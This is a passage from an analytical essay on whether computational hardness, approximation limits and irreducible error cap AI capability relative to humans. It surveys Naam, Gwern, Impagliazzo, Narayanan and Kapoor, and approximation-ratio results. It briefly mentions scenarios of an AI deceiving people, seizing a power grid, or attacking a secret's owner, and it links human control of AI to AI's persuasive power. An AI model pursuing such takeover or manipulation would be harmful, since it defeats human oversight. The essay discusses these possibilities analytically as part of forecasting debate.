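The ceiling also depends on each AI starting its design from nothing. If each one could add its work to its predecessor's, the equation would become (x′)² = x² + 4x, and the sequence 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 would continue to grow without limit. The percentage gains would still shrink, so there would be no explosion, but the AIs would eventually be far more intelligent than the team. Naam's figures also exclude outside improvements in hardware.

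Naam's real-world example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design chips that then help to design the next chips. This loop didn't produce a sudden takeoff, and the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. That is fair evidence against an explosion. But steady doubling is exponential growth, and the model with squared difficulty predicts shrinking gains, so Intel's history doesn't support a low ceiling either. (The number of engineers and computers working on the problem may also have grown, which the model ignores.)

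Naam's argument does not depend on NP-hardness. A problem whose solution time grows as n² is in P, so a proof that P = NP would not refute the argument.

### "Hardness" as a replacement for "intelligence"

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term*, published on an investment firm's website, Keith Adams (2026) wants to change the terms of the debate, objecting that no definition of intelligence lets anyone prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. Complexity theory does have a precise notion of hardness, which doesn't depend on the details of the computer and classifies a problem by what every possible method would need to solve it, including methods nobody has thought of.

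Adams concludes from this that people who want drastic restrictions on AI should have to justify them with something as rigorous as complexity theory, instead of intuitions about how a very intelligent machine would behave. Adams also concludes that hard problems could themselves keep AI under control. Cryptography already uses hard problems to constrain attackers, who must solve one to read a message without the key. Adams expects AI systems to run into hard problems in the ordinary course of things too, just as people do.

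The comparison with cryptography needs a different kind of hardness from the one in the numbered argument. A cipher is useful only if breaking it is hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that P ≠ NP would not tell us how common the hard cases are. Even if P ≠ NP, someone could break a cipher by finding a weakness in the particular problem it uses. Adams wrote in April that serious people mostly weren't worried about AI defeating cryptography. In November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation that AI had made mathematical discoveries too dangerous to publish. Rumours are weak evidence, but Adams can no longer set this worry aside so quickly.

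Adams is right that "intelligence" is vague, and a forecast is easier to test if it names a task and a level of performance. But replacing the word doesn't show that the dangers people fear involve computationally hard problems. Adams mentions scenarios in which an AI deceives people or takes over a power grid, but doesn't identify a step in either that requires solving a large NP-hard problem exactly.

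### A modest claim and a strong one

If P ≠ NP, the first three steps show that no AI will reliably find exact optima on large worst-case instances of NP-hard problems. A forecaster can be almost as confident of this modest claim as of P ≠ NP itself. The strong claim, that AI cannot far exceed people at these tasks, also needs the premise that people already do nearly as well as any agent could with a feasible amount of computation.

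Suppose the best any feasible program can do is plan a delivery company's routes to within 1% of the shortest possible distance. If the company's human planners produce routes 15% longer than the shortest possible, the best program would cut the distance by about 12%. If their routes are only 1.5% longer, it would cut the distance by about 0.5%. The routing problem is equally hard in both cases, so a forecaster can't work out the possible improvement from its hardness alone and also needs to measure how well the planners do.

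Gwern breaks the missing premise into three claims: that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, that this brings only slightly greater rewards, and that slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run. Each could be false even if the others are true. Gwern rejects the argument partly because real tasks rarely require exact answers in the worst case.

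Some writers who stress hardness make only the modest claim. Raye says there is "a great deal of room above us", and the LessWrong post's author, replying to comments, called complexity a "soft limit". The technologist Nathan Myhrvold came closer to the strong claim. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he argued that some mathematical problems would always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people working at the boundary of such problems need never run out of work.

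The most direct reply is that people face the same limits. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's argument that P ≠ NP would restrict all digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well, so we can't infer a difference between people and machines from it. To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Computers beat people at chess, for example, even though neither can search every line of play to the end.

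Mathematics is a harder test of Myhrvold's view, and the evidence from it counts against him. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard in general, for human mathematicians as well as computers. Yet in November 2026 Anthropic's AI proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for well over a century.

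## The view that near-optimal answers are enough

A delivery company needs good routes before the vans leave, but they don't have to be the shortest possible. It has an advantage if its routes are better than its competitors'. According to the second view of computational limits, most valuable tasks are like this. People who hold it accept that no AI will reliably find exact optima for large worst-case problems, but they think this will make little difference to what AI can achieve.

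Gwern makes the fullest case for this view by examining the assumptions needed to get from a hardness theorem to a forecast of weak AI.

### Six assumptions behind the hardness argument

The theorem covers the worst case, and real inputs may be much easier. Programmers often sort lists with a method called Quicksort, which can take hundreds of billions of steps on an unlucky list of a million items. Another method, merge sort, never needs more than about 20 million steps for a list that long, but Quicksort is usually faster. Gwern mentions, however, that an attacker who can choose the list can force the slow case, so how hard a typical input is depends on who supplies it.

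The theorem also concerns exact answers. Naam's example of a hard problem was computational chemistry, but chemists get useful results from approximations that need far less computation. For some problems, though, even getting within a certain ratio of the optimum is NP-hard. This follows from the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI has proved, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*.

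Randomised algorithms are another possible way around computational hardness. For example, a computer can check whether a large number is prime by repeating a quick test with randomly chosen settings. A number that isn't prime passes each test at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 50 in a row is less than 1 in 10³⁰. But this is probably the weakest point on the list, because most complexity theorists believe that any problem with a fast randomised method also has a fast method that uses no randomness. If they are right, randomness can save time but can't make an NP-hard problem easy unless P = NP.

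Complexity classes ignore constant factors such as hardware speed. If an exact method's running time doubles with each added item, faster hardware only slightly increases the size of the problems it can solve, but the same hardware lets fast approximate methods handle far larger problems.

Sometimes an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person will manage well if the owner puts barcodes on the floor. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency similarly got around encryption by tapping cables, planting hardware and hacking the computers where people read their messages.

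The last assumption is that being slightly better brings only slightly greater rewards. This doesn't hold in a horse race, where a horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the whole first prize.

Some of these objections, such as randomness, would not defeat the forecast of weak AI on their own, though Gwern considers any one of them enough. A further objection is that AI could change a great deal without solving larger problems than people can. A Go champion takes more than 15 years to train, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a champion program as many times as they like.

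*10 quick takes about AGI*, a list posted on LessWrong, says more bluntly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability. A particular instance of a hard problem may have regularities to exploit, and an agent may not need to solve it at all.

This view goes too far as a general rule. If every known exact method for a problem takes exponential time, there is good reason to expect trouble with large instances. The list's author also makes an exception in the comments for some ciphers, which the author expects to withstand even a superintelligence. The author doubts that this would matter much, because a superintelligence could attack the owner of the secret instead.

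### How a small advantage could have a large effect

Most of Gwern's examples of valuable small advantages involve competition. An investor who beats the market by 1% a year can eventually make a fortune. Shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit, so a company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its planning would have a major advantage over its rivals.

Advantages can also build up over repeated contests. At his peak, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen had a rating of 2882, while the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

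1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94.

Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game, which ignores draws, and calculates that Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. But 94% is already a large advantage. A player with a 55% chance in each game would win only 59% of five-game matches, so a slight advantage takes many more games to become decisive.

A cat has about 760 million neurons, roughly eleven times as many as a house mouse, but it doesn't seem eleven times as intelligent. Humans have 86 billion, or 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern infers that each extra neuron added less intelligence than the one before, yet humans came to control the planet. This is good evidence that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences, but weaker evidence that small advantages can, because the gap between a person and a cat may not be small.

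A small advantage is also worth less if rivals can buy it. If every shipping company used the same AI planner, none would gain on the others, and customers would probably get most of the savings through lower prices.

### Optiland and the five worlds

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks much of the world this view describes has already arrived. In a 2013 book chapter, he imagined life if P equalled NP, with great advances in medicine, translation and the recognition and generation of video. Fortnow (2026), in *Complexity in the Era of AI and Data-Driven Computing*, says much of this is coming true because of faster computers, better optimisation and AI, while cryptographic protocols remain secure. He calls this world Optiland.

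He also calls it "seemingly impossible", because complexity theory suggests we can't have both. Impagliazzo's 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* describes five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard NP problems turn out to be. It illustrates them with a story about Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate his pupil Gauss, the future mathematician, by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve in class. Grouse must be able to present the answer afterwards.

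| World | What is true there | How Grouse does |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | He fails, because Gauss can quickly find any answer that Grouse can quickly check |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding them is also hard | He might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but not along with their answers | He can defeat Gauss, but can't solve the problem either |
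| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | He chooses an answer, builds a problem from it and wins |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | He and a favourite pupil can choose a problem aloud in class that both can answer and Gauss can't |

Agreeing on a secret in public is the basis of public-key cryptography, which protects web browsing and messaging. Like other encryption, it needs problems that are hard on average. In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average, so we can't live in both Heuristica and Cryptomania. Yet Optiland looks like a mixture of the two.

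Fortnow argues in *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024) that solving the problems people meet in practice is different from solving problems easily on average. Impagliazzo's definition of Heuristica covers every distribution of inputs that a computer can generate quickly, including those cryptographers use because they are hard. Delivery routing and timetabling problems come from a much narrower range, and nobody chose them to be hard. Computers could therefore solve nearly all of them while ciphers remain secure.

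Fortnow doesn't have a mathematical account of which inputs are easy. Researchers who work on SAT solvers (programs for problems like 3-SAT) suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard. This is plausible, but without a theory we can only find out whether a new kind of problem is easy in practice by trying it.

The cryptographic half of Optiland looks less secure than it did. Even in 1995, Impagliazzo called public-key cryptography "fragile at best" because it relied on a few problems that people had failed to solve. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes an attack on McEliece, a system that had survived for nearly 50 years. Researchers developed the attack with help from AI and published it in August 2026. By preliminary estimates, it finds a key with less computation than the US standards agency's security threshold requires.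 According to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), Scott Aaronson is "virtually certain" that the rumours of unpublished AI discoveries in cryptography are true, though no AI had publicly broken widely used encryption by late November.

If public-key cryptography turned out to be impossible, we would probably be living in Minicrypt, where many NP problems are still hard. AI would not gain a general method for solving them, but forecasters would lose one of their best examples of something no AI can do.

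### Problems that are hard in practice too

A complexity theorist who replied to Gwern's essay online in 2016 accepted the points about worst cases, constant factors and unproven conjectures, but argued that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. The theorist's examples included predicting chaotic systems and working out who would win a game of Go from a random position if both sides played perfectly. The theorist thought that even a computer the size of the galaxy might not solve the Go problem before the end of the universe.

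The theorist agreed that an AI could still beat every human at Go, but objected to forecasts that treat AI as all-powerful. An AI might be unable to predict, for example, how the world would react to its political manoeuvres. Gwern answered with John von Neumann's idea that we can predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For instance, an engineer who can't predict a river's floods can build a dam to control them. This is a good reply when the agent has some means of control, but a political plan may have to work before the agent has any.

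Chaos also shows that near-optimal answers are enough only when the optimum itself is good. The best possible forecast of the temperature in Paris on a particular day two years from now is probably little better than the average for that time of year. An AI could match that forecast and still be no help to someone planning an outdoor wedding.

The theorist also listed everyday problems that AI would be unable to solve fully, including protein folding, theorem proving and flight scheduling. Results on protein folding mostly support Gwern's view. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in standard simplified models, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Natural proteins are probably much easier than the worst case because evolution favours those that fold reliably. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed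 to prove for generations. The theorist expected computers' flight schedules to remain extremely far from optimal. Gwern's view implies that they can get close, which researchers can test by measuring the schedules' optimality gaps.

Impagliazzo also worried that a series of easy problems can become hard. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to think of it. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking of it. A researcher spends one hour thinking of a problem and two hours solving it, and the solution leads to a second problem. That problem took three hours to reach, so it may take six to solve, and a third, reached after nine hours, may take 18. The total triples with each problem, reaching 3¹⁰ = 59,049 hours, or nearly seven years, after ten. Nobody knows whether real research behaves like this, but success on separate problems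 doesn't guarantee success on a long chain of them.

Optimisation can also lead away from typical cases. Suppose a chip designer wants the smallest circuit that does a certain job, and has a program that correctly checks nearly all circuits. The smallest circuits are unusual, and Impagliazzo saw no reason why they shouldn't be the ones the checker gets wrong.

Approximation errors can also accumulate, as a commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* pointed out. If each step of a 50-step plan works 99% of the time, the whole plan works only about 61% of the time, unless the agent can notice and correct failures along the way.

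### From "not forbidden" to a forecast

If the hardness argument fails, forecasters lose one reason to expect weak AI without gaining one to expect strong AI. For example, no known theorem forbids an AI from settling P versus NP. Yet Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. To prove that P ≠ NP, someone would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those that work in ways nobody has thought of. AI has proved a great deal since June, and Fortnow may turn out to be wrong. But the grounds for doubting him come from AI's record in mathematics, since no known theorem ruled out such a proof even when computers could barely prove anything.

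Results that make hard problems look easier can also be misleading about how hard those problems are in practice. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper claiming to refute the exponential time hypothesis explicitly draws no conclusions about solving formulas in practice. Even a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

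Gwern says that deriving limits on AI from computing resources requires a much more detailed analysis, one that connects algorithms to performance on tasks, and performance to economic, military or social results. Predicting large effects from AI requires the same analysis.

One claim behind this view is that solvers can get close to the optimum on typical instances. The usual evidence is a list of successes, such as the record traveling salesman tours, but people tend to publish successes. A commenter on *Rethinking Heuristica* writes that SAT solvers often fail in practice, and that these failures are rarely published because they aren't news.

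The second claim is that small margins can have large effects. A forecast depends more on this claim as the evidence for the first gets stronger, because if existing software is already nearly optimal, the small improvement a better AI can make has to matter a lot. If existing software is far from optimal, a better AI has much more to gain, but then the claim that typical instances are easy still needs evidence.

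## The view that people are already close to the best possible

In Simon's experiments with random symbols, no amount of computation would let anyone guess right more than 70% of the time. According to the third view of AI's limits, many important tasks are partly unpredictable in the same way, and skilled people already do nearly as well at them as any agent could. This argument doesn't depend on computational hardness, so a better algorithm would not get around it.

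### Two ways to have little headroom

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine an agent that has as much computing power as it wants and is limited only by the laws of physics. A weaker AI can't do anything that this agent can't, so the argument doesn't depend on how AI systems will work.

They describe two ways for a task to have little headroom. It may be so easy that people do it almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who knows the game can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Or the task may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, which they call a "low ceiling".

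Their main examples of low ceilings come from chaotic systems such as the weather. Even perfect instruments would not remove the limit on forecasts, because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, and chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects large-scale motion, surprisingly quickly. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed, and it could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, but it could not recover the information that chaos has made unavailable.

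The human brain may be partly chaotic too. Single neurons can behave chaotically, though researchers don't know how much this affects the brain as a whole. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

A proof that a ceiling exists doesn't show that people are near it. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, grants that there is some barrier to prediction but says it could be close to today's best forecasts or "light-years beyond". Heninger and Johnson themselves say that many tasks undoubtedly have plenty of headroom.

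### People with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the stronger claim that people are already near the ceiling in many areas. They point out that human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, while better knowledge and tools have enormously increased human power over the environment. They therefore compare AI with people who have tools, including AI, and see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

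People who hold this view agree that humans have limits, especially speed. In chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it chooses. But they argue that most work doesn't require fast reactions or long calculations. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in control of the whole system.

In slides for a 2025 World Bank talk on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking mainly helps with computational limits. A medical researcher, for example, still has to wait for a trial to find out whether a drug works.

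In many areas, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and AI to face a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from randomness in the events themselves. Forecasting shows how this works. A common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has probability q given the available information, and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

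q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can bring the last term down to zero by stating exactly q. But q(1 − q) remains, however well the forecaster reasons.

*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives sport as an example. In a game between two top teams, a forecaster may not be able to do much better than give the favourite a 60% chance. The best expected score is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing about sport and says 50% can expect 0.25, so expertise improves the score by only 0.01.

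### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of limit to hold in two areas. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when they have "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

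The condition about self-interest excludes many experiments on persuasion. Some only record whether people say they believe a claim after talking to an AI. Others measure whether they will give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Success in such tests wouldn't show that an AI could talk people into something dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. In forecasting, people's stated probabilities often don't match how frequently the events happen, and in persuasion, people run out of patience. The predictions have no dates or probabilities, and "meaningfully" is not quantified. An AI that beat individual pundits would therefore not refute the forecasting prediction, but one that repeatedly beat trained teams by a clear margin would.

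The result also depends on which tools the people have. If they can use the AI they are competing against, they can match it by copying its answers, however good the best possible performance is. Such a contest can show only whether people add anything to the AI's answers. The forecasting prediction is easier to test because it involves only simple tools.

### Is the ceiling at the human level?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025) is the main reply. The group, which expects much faster AI progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think people have reached that limit. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for accurate forecasts of elections. People also differ greatly in skill, and the best person in a city of a million will usually outperform the best in a village of 100.

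The group also argues that earlier claims of a ceiling would have been wrong. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters. By 2010 the best were individual "superforecasters", people the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified as unusually accurate, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters.

This history shows that the best performance so far is a poor guide to the ceiling. The ceiling may still be close, because records can keep improving by small amounts as they approach a limit. The men's 100-metre record fell from 10.6 seconds in 1912 to 9.58 in 2009, an improvement of less than 10% in almost a century. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room to improve at it.

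Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that the argument about evolution misses their point, because they don't think biology determines human ability. They also explained that irreducible error isn't fixed. Better polls and training can make forecasts much more accurate, and AI research may contribute to that training. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

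This answer accounts for forecasters' past improvement, which could have come from better data and training. But the main claim still needs evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect extra computation to add little, and only measurement could show whether they are right.

Human scores alone can't provide that measurement. In the sports example, suppose the favourite's star player is injured for half the games. The team wins 80% of games with the star and 40% without, so it wins 60% overall. A forecaster who always says 60% has a score of 0.24 and appears perfectly calibrated, because the team does win 60% of its games. But a forecaster who finds out whether the star is playing can expect 0.16 for half the games and 0.24 for the rest, an average of 0.20. You couldn't tell from the first forecaster's record that a better score was possible.

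A single agent that outperforms people can prove that they were below the best possible performance. To show that people have reached it, someone would need evidence that their remaining error is random. Repeated failures by better-equipped agents to outperform people would be weaker evidence.

### Getting more information

Checking for injuries improved the score by 0.04, four times as much as expertise did when nobody knew who was playing. An agent that is already doing as well as its information allows can often do better by gathering more.

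Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025) describes how an AI could watch an audience's faces and social media posts during a candidate's speech and revise the words on the teleprompter as the candidate spoke. Adjusting the speech to the audience's reactions might persuade more people, even if no AI could write a much better speech in advance than a good speechwriter.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people can use new information too, and they write in their guide that better data can help both sides. This is convincing for opinion polls, which a human team can read as easily as an AI can, but less so for the speech, because no speechwriter could read a thousand faces and rewrite the next sentence in time. The campaign would have to leave the rewriting to the AI, much as a chess player does best by accepting the program's moves.

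Some information will remain out of reach, such as a decision that a president hasn't made yet. The possibility of gathering more data weakens the argument for a ceiling most where useful facts exist but people haven't had the time or money to collect them.

### The same quality at a lower cost

An AI that only equals the best people can still change a great deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster whether a project to prevent colds would succeed. The answer took five minutes and cost $8, while hiring a team of human superforecasters could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

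Suppose a company has 1,000 questions about its future and $100,000 to spend. If a human team costs $20,000 per question, the company can get expert answers to five and must guess the other 995. If experts have a Brier score of 0.20 and guesses have a score of 0.25, the company's average score is 0.24975. An AI as accurate as the experts could answer all 1,000 questions for $8,000, with an average score of 0.20. The company's forecasts would be much better even though the AI hasn't exceeded the best human performance.

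Speed can also improve quality directly. In experiments described by Import AI (2026), AI was more persuasive than expert humans, but coached experts could match an AI limited to human speeds and message lengths. The experts' disadvantage therefore came largely from how quickly the AI could supply information. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, consider speed irrelevant in most areas.

Speed and numbers have diminishing returns too. One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easy money. Second Thoughts raises a similar doubt about millions of copies of an AI as able as a Nobel laureate, since existing scientists may already be finding most of the ideas that are ready to be found. Large numbers of fast copies would also have their full effect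 only if they worked without close human supervision, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising them.

### From two tasks to many

If AI never becomes much better than people at forecasting, that may be little evidence about how well it will do other work. AGI Friday agrees that forecasting leaves little room for improvement and expects AI to become only slightly better than people at it. But it argues that most tasks leave much more room, as chess, mathematics and programming do. The post compares the forecasting test to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, where an AI's failure to beat people would be no reason to expect it to be weak at other tasks.

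Alexander gives the test more weight. He writes that he has thought about this prediction longer than about any of Narayanan and Kapoor's others without finding a decisive refutation. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, he would expect AI to pass the best humans in other skills too. He wrote in mid-2026 that there should be a decisive answer within two years.

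AGI Friday's objection seems right about the first of these outcomes. A plateau could come from a limit that applies only to forecasting, and only results from many different tasks could show that people are generally near the limit. AI's record in mathematics already counts against that general claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have withdrawn either prediction. None of the titles in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, a list of their main essays up to August 2026, indicates a revision. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended their general framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. In their 2025 guide, they had already acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself.

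Much of that framework could still hold if the two predictions fail. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly mainly because companies and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology, and that argument doesn't depend on a limit to AI's abilities. Their confidence that people can control advanced AI depends more on the predictions. They argue that control will be much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, especially if it doesn't become superhuman at persuasion.

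## How close to the optimum efficient algorithms are guaranteed to get

A near-optimal answer is useful only if a computer can find one. For some NP-hard problems, an efficient algorithm can get within 1% of the best answer on every possible input. For others, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a thousandth of the best value unless P = NP. (Here, an efficient algorithm is one that is fast in the sense used to define P.)

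The table gives approximation ratios for seven problems. The ratio is a multiple of the best value for minimization problems and a fraction of it for maximization problems.

| Problem | Efficient algorithms can guarantee | Ruled out unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any fixed percentage from the best | the exact best |
| Travelling salesman, points on a flat map | any fixed percentage from the best | the exact best |
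| Travelling salesman, detours never shorter | just under 1.5 times the shortest | within about 1% of the shortest |
| Vertex cover | 2 times the smallest | any fixed ratio below 2 |
| MAX-CUT | 0.878 of the largest | any fixed fraction above 0.878 |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the most | any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Clique | almost nothing | 1/n^0.99 of the largest |

### From any percentage to almost nothing

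Knapsack is the easiest of the seven. Suppose you have 50 items and want a selection within the weight limit that is worth at least 99% of the best one. An algorithm can first round each item's value down to a whole number of units, where a unit is 1/5,000 of the value of the most valuable item. Rounding removes less than 50 units in total, or 1% of the most valuable item's value. The best selection is worth at least as much as that item (assuming each item fits on its own), so the loss is also less than 1% of the best selection's value. The algorithm then fills in a table of the lightest way to reach each total value from 0 to 250,000 units. With one row per item, the table has about 12.5 million entries, which a laptop can easily handle, and halving the permitted error only doubles its size.

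In 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found efficient algorithms that get within any fixed percentage of the shortest route through a set of points on a flat map. In one version of Arora's method, the number of steps grows as n(log n)^(c/ε), where n is the number of points, ε is the permitted error and c is a constant. For 1,000 points, an error of 1% and c = 1, the factor (log n)^(c/ε) alone is about 10¹⁰⁰. Later versions are much faster, but their running time still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An algorithm can therefore meet the formal definition of efficiency and still be too slow to use at the precision someone wants.

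Guarantees for the travelling salesman problem are weaker when the distances don't come from a flat map, even if a detour is never shorter than the direct leg. Christofides's algorithm guarantees a tour at most 3/2 times the shortest length, and that ratio stood for more than forty years until Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved it in 2020 by about 10⁻³⁶. Hardness results rule out only guarantees within about 1% of the shortest route, so much better guarantees may still be possible. If detours can be shorter, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within even a million times the shortest length unless P = NP. This is because a few legs can have length 1 while all the others are so long that any tour within the ratio has to avoid them, and finding a tour that avoids them is NP-hard.

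The vertex cover problem is to choose the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. For example, a city might want to watch every road with cameras at as few junctions as possible. A simple rule is to pick any unwatched road, put cameras at both ends and repeat until every road is watched. No two of the picked roads share a junction, so any solution needs a separate camera for each. The rule uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

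MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so as to separate as many linked pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each point separates half the links on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in the 1990s. It first gives every point an arrow of length one in a many-dimensional space, and arranges the arrows so that those of linked points are as far apart in direction as possible. A link whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite ways. Every division into two groups corresponds to an arrangement that uses only two opposite directions, so the best arrangement's total score is at least the number of links the best division separates. A computer can find the best arrangement efficiently to any precision.

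The method then cuts the space in two with a random plane through the arrows' common starting point. The plane separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/180°. At about 134°, this probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845, so the ratio of probability to score is 0.878. The ratio is higher at every other angle, so on average the method separates at least 0.878 times the largest possible number of links.

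MAX-3SAT is the version of 3-SAT that asks for a setting satisfying as many of the three-switch conditions as possible, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Three switches have eight settings, and only one of them (A off, B on, C off) violates this condition. If a coin toss decides every switch, each condition holds with probability 7/8. The expected number of satisfied conditions is the sum of these probabilities, even when conditions share switches, so coin tosses satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average.

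Some setting must do at least as well as the average. To find one without relying on luck, a computer can go through the switches one at a time and choose the position that gives the higher expected number of satisfied conditions. This expected number never falls, so the final setting satisfies at least 7/8 of the conditions.

An efficient algorithm can guarantee satisfying 7/8 of the conditions, the same fraction that coin tosses satisfy on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any larger fixed fraction, even when some setting satisfies every condition.

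A clique is a set of points that are all linked to each other, such as a group of people who all know one another. Håstad and David Zuckerman showed that there is almost no useful guarantee for finding the largest clique. For large enough networks of n points, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the largest clique has more than n^0.9 points or fewer than n^0.1. If a million people were a large enough network for this to apply, no efficient method could reliably distinguish a network with a group of 250,000 mutual acquaintances from one whose largest such group has four.

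### Why even approximation can be hard

An ordinary proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't show that approximating it is hard. Suppose someone translates a difficult puzzle into a million 3-SAT conditions, so that some setting of the variables satisfies them all only if the puzzle has a solution. If the puzzle has no solution, a setting might still satisfy 999,999 of them. An algorithm guaranteed to satisfy 99% of the conditions could then satisfy the same number whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

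The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which several groups proved in the early 1990s, lets us avoid this. It gives a way to rewrite the solution to any problem in NP so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols. A correct solution always passes. If there is no solution, the checker finds an error with at least some fixed probability, no matter what text it is given.

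Each random choice the checker could make amounts to a condition on a few symbols, so the check is a list of conditions. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) use Irit Dinur's version of the theorem, which turns one list of 3-SAT conditions into another. If the original conditions can all be satisfied at once, so can the new ones. If not, every setting of the variables violates at least a fixed fraction of the new conditions. The new list is longer than the original only by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the original's length.

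If this fraction were 5%, an algorithm guaranteed to satisfy more than 95% of the largest possible number of conditions would solve the original problem. The original list would have a solution exactly when the algorithm satisfied more than 95% of the new list. Such an algorithm therefore can't be efficient unless P = NP. The rewriting resembles an error-correcting code, in which changing one letter of a message changes many letters of the coded version. If even one condition in the original list has to fail, many conditions throughout the new list fail too.

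To get from a small gap to an exact threshold such as 7/8, researchers first widen the gap by combining many checks into one. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) describes the result as a labelling problem, in which each point of a network gets a label and each link has a rule about the labels at its two ends. With enough possible labels, it is NP-hard to tell whether some labelling obeys every rule or none obeys more than 1% of them. Håstad encoded each label as a long string of bits and designed a check that reads only three bits at a time, which led to the threshold of 7/8.

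The same approach didn't give exact thresholds for every problem. For MAX-CUT, it showed only that guaranteeing more than 16/17 (about 0.941) of the optimum is NP-hard. For vertex cover, the best such result that Fei and colleagues report is that guaranteeing a ratio below √2 (about 1.41) is NP-hard, while the camera rule guarantees a ratio of 2.

### The Unique Games proof

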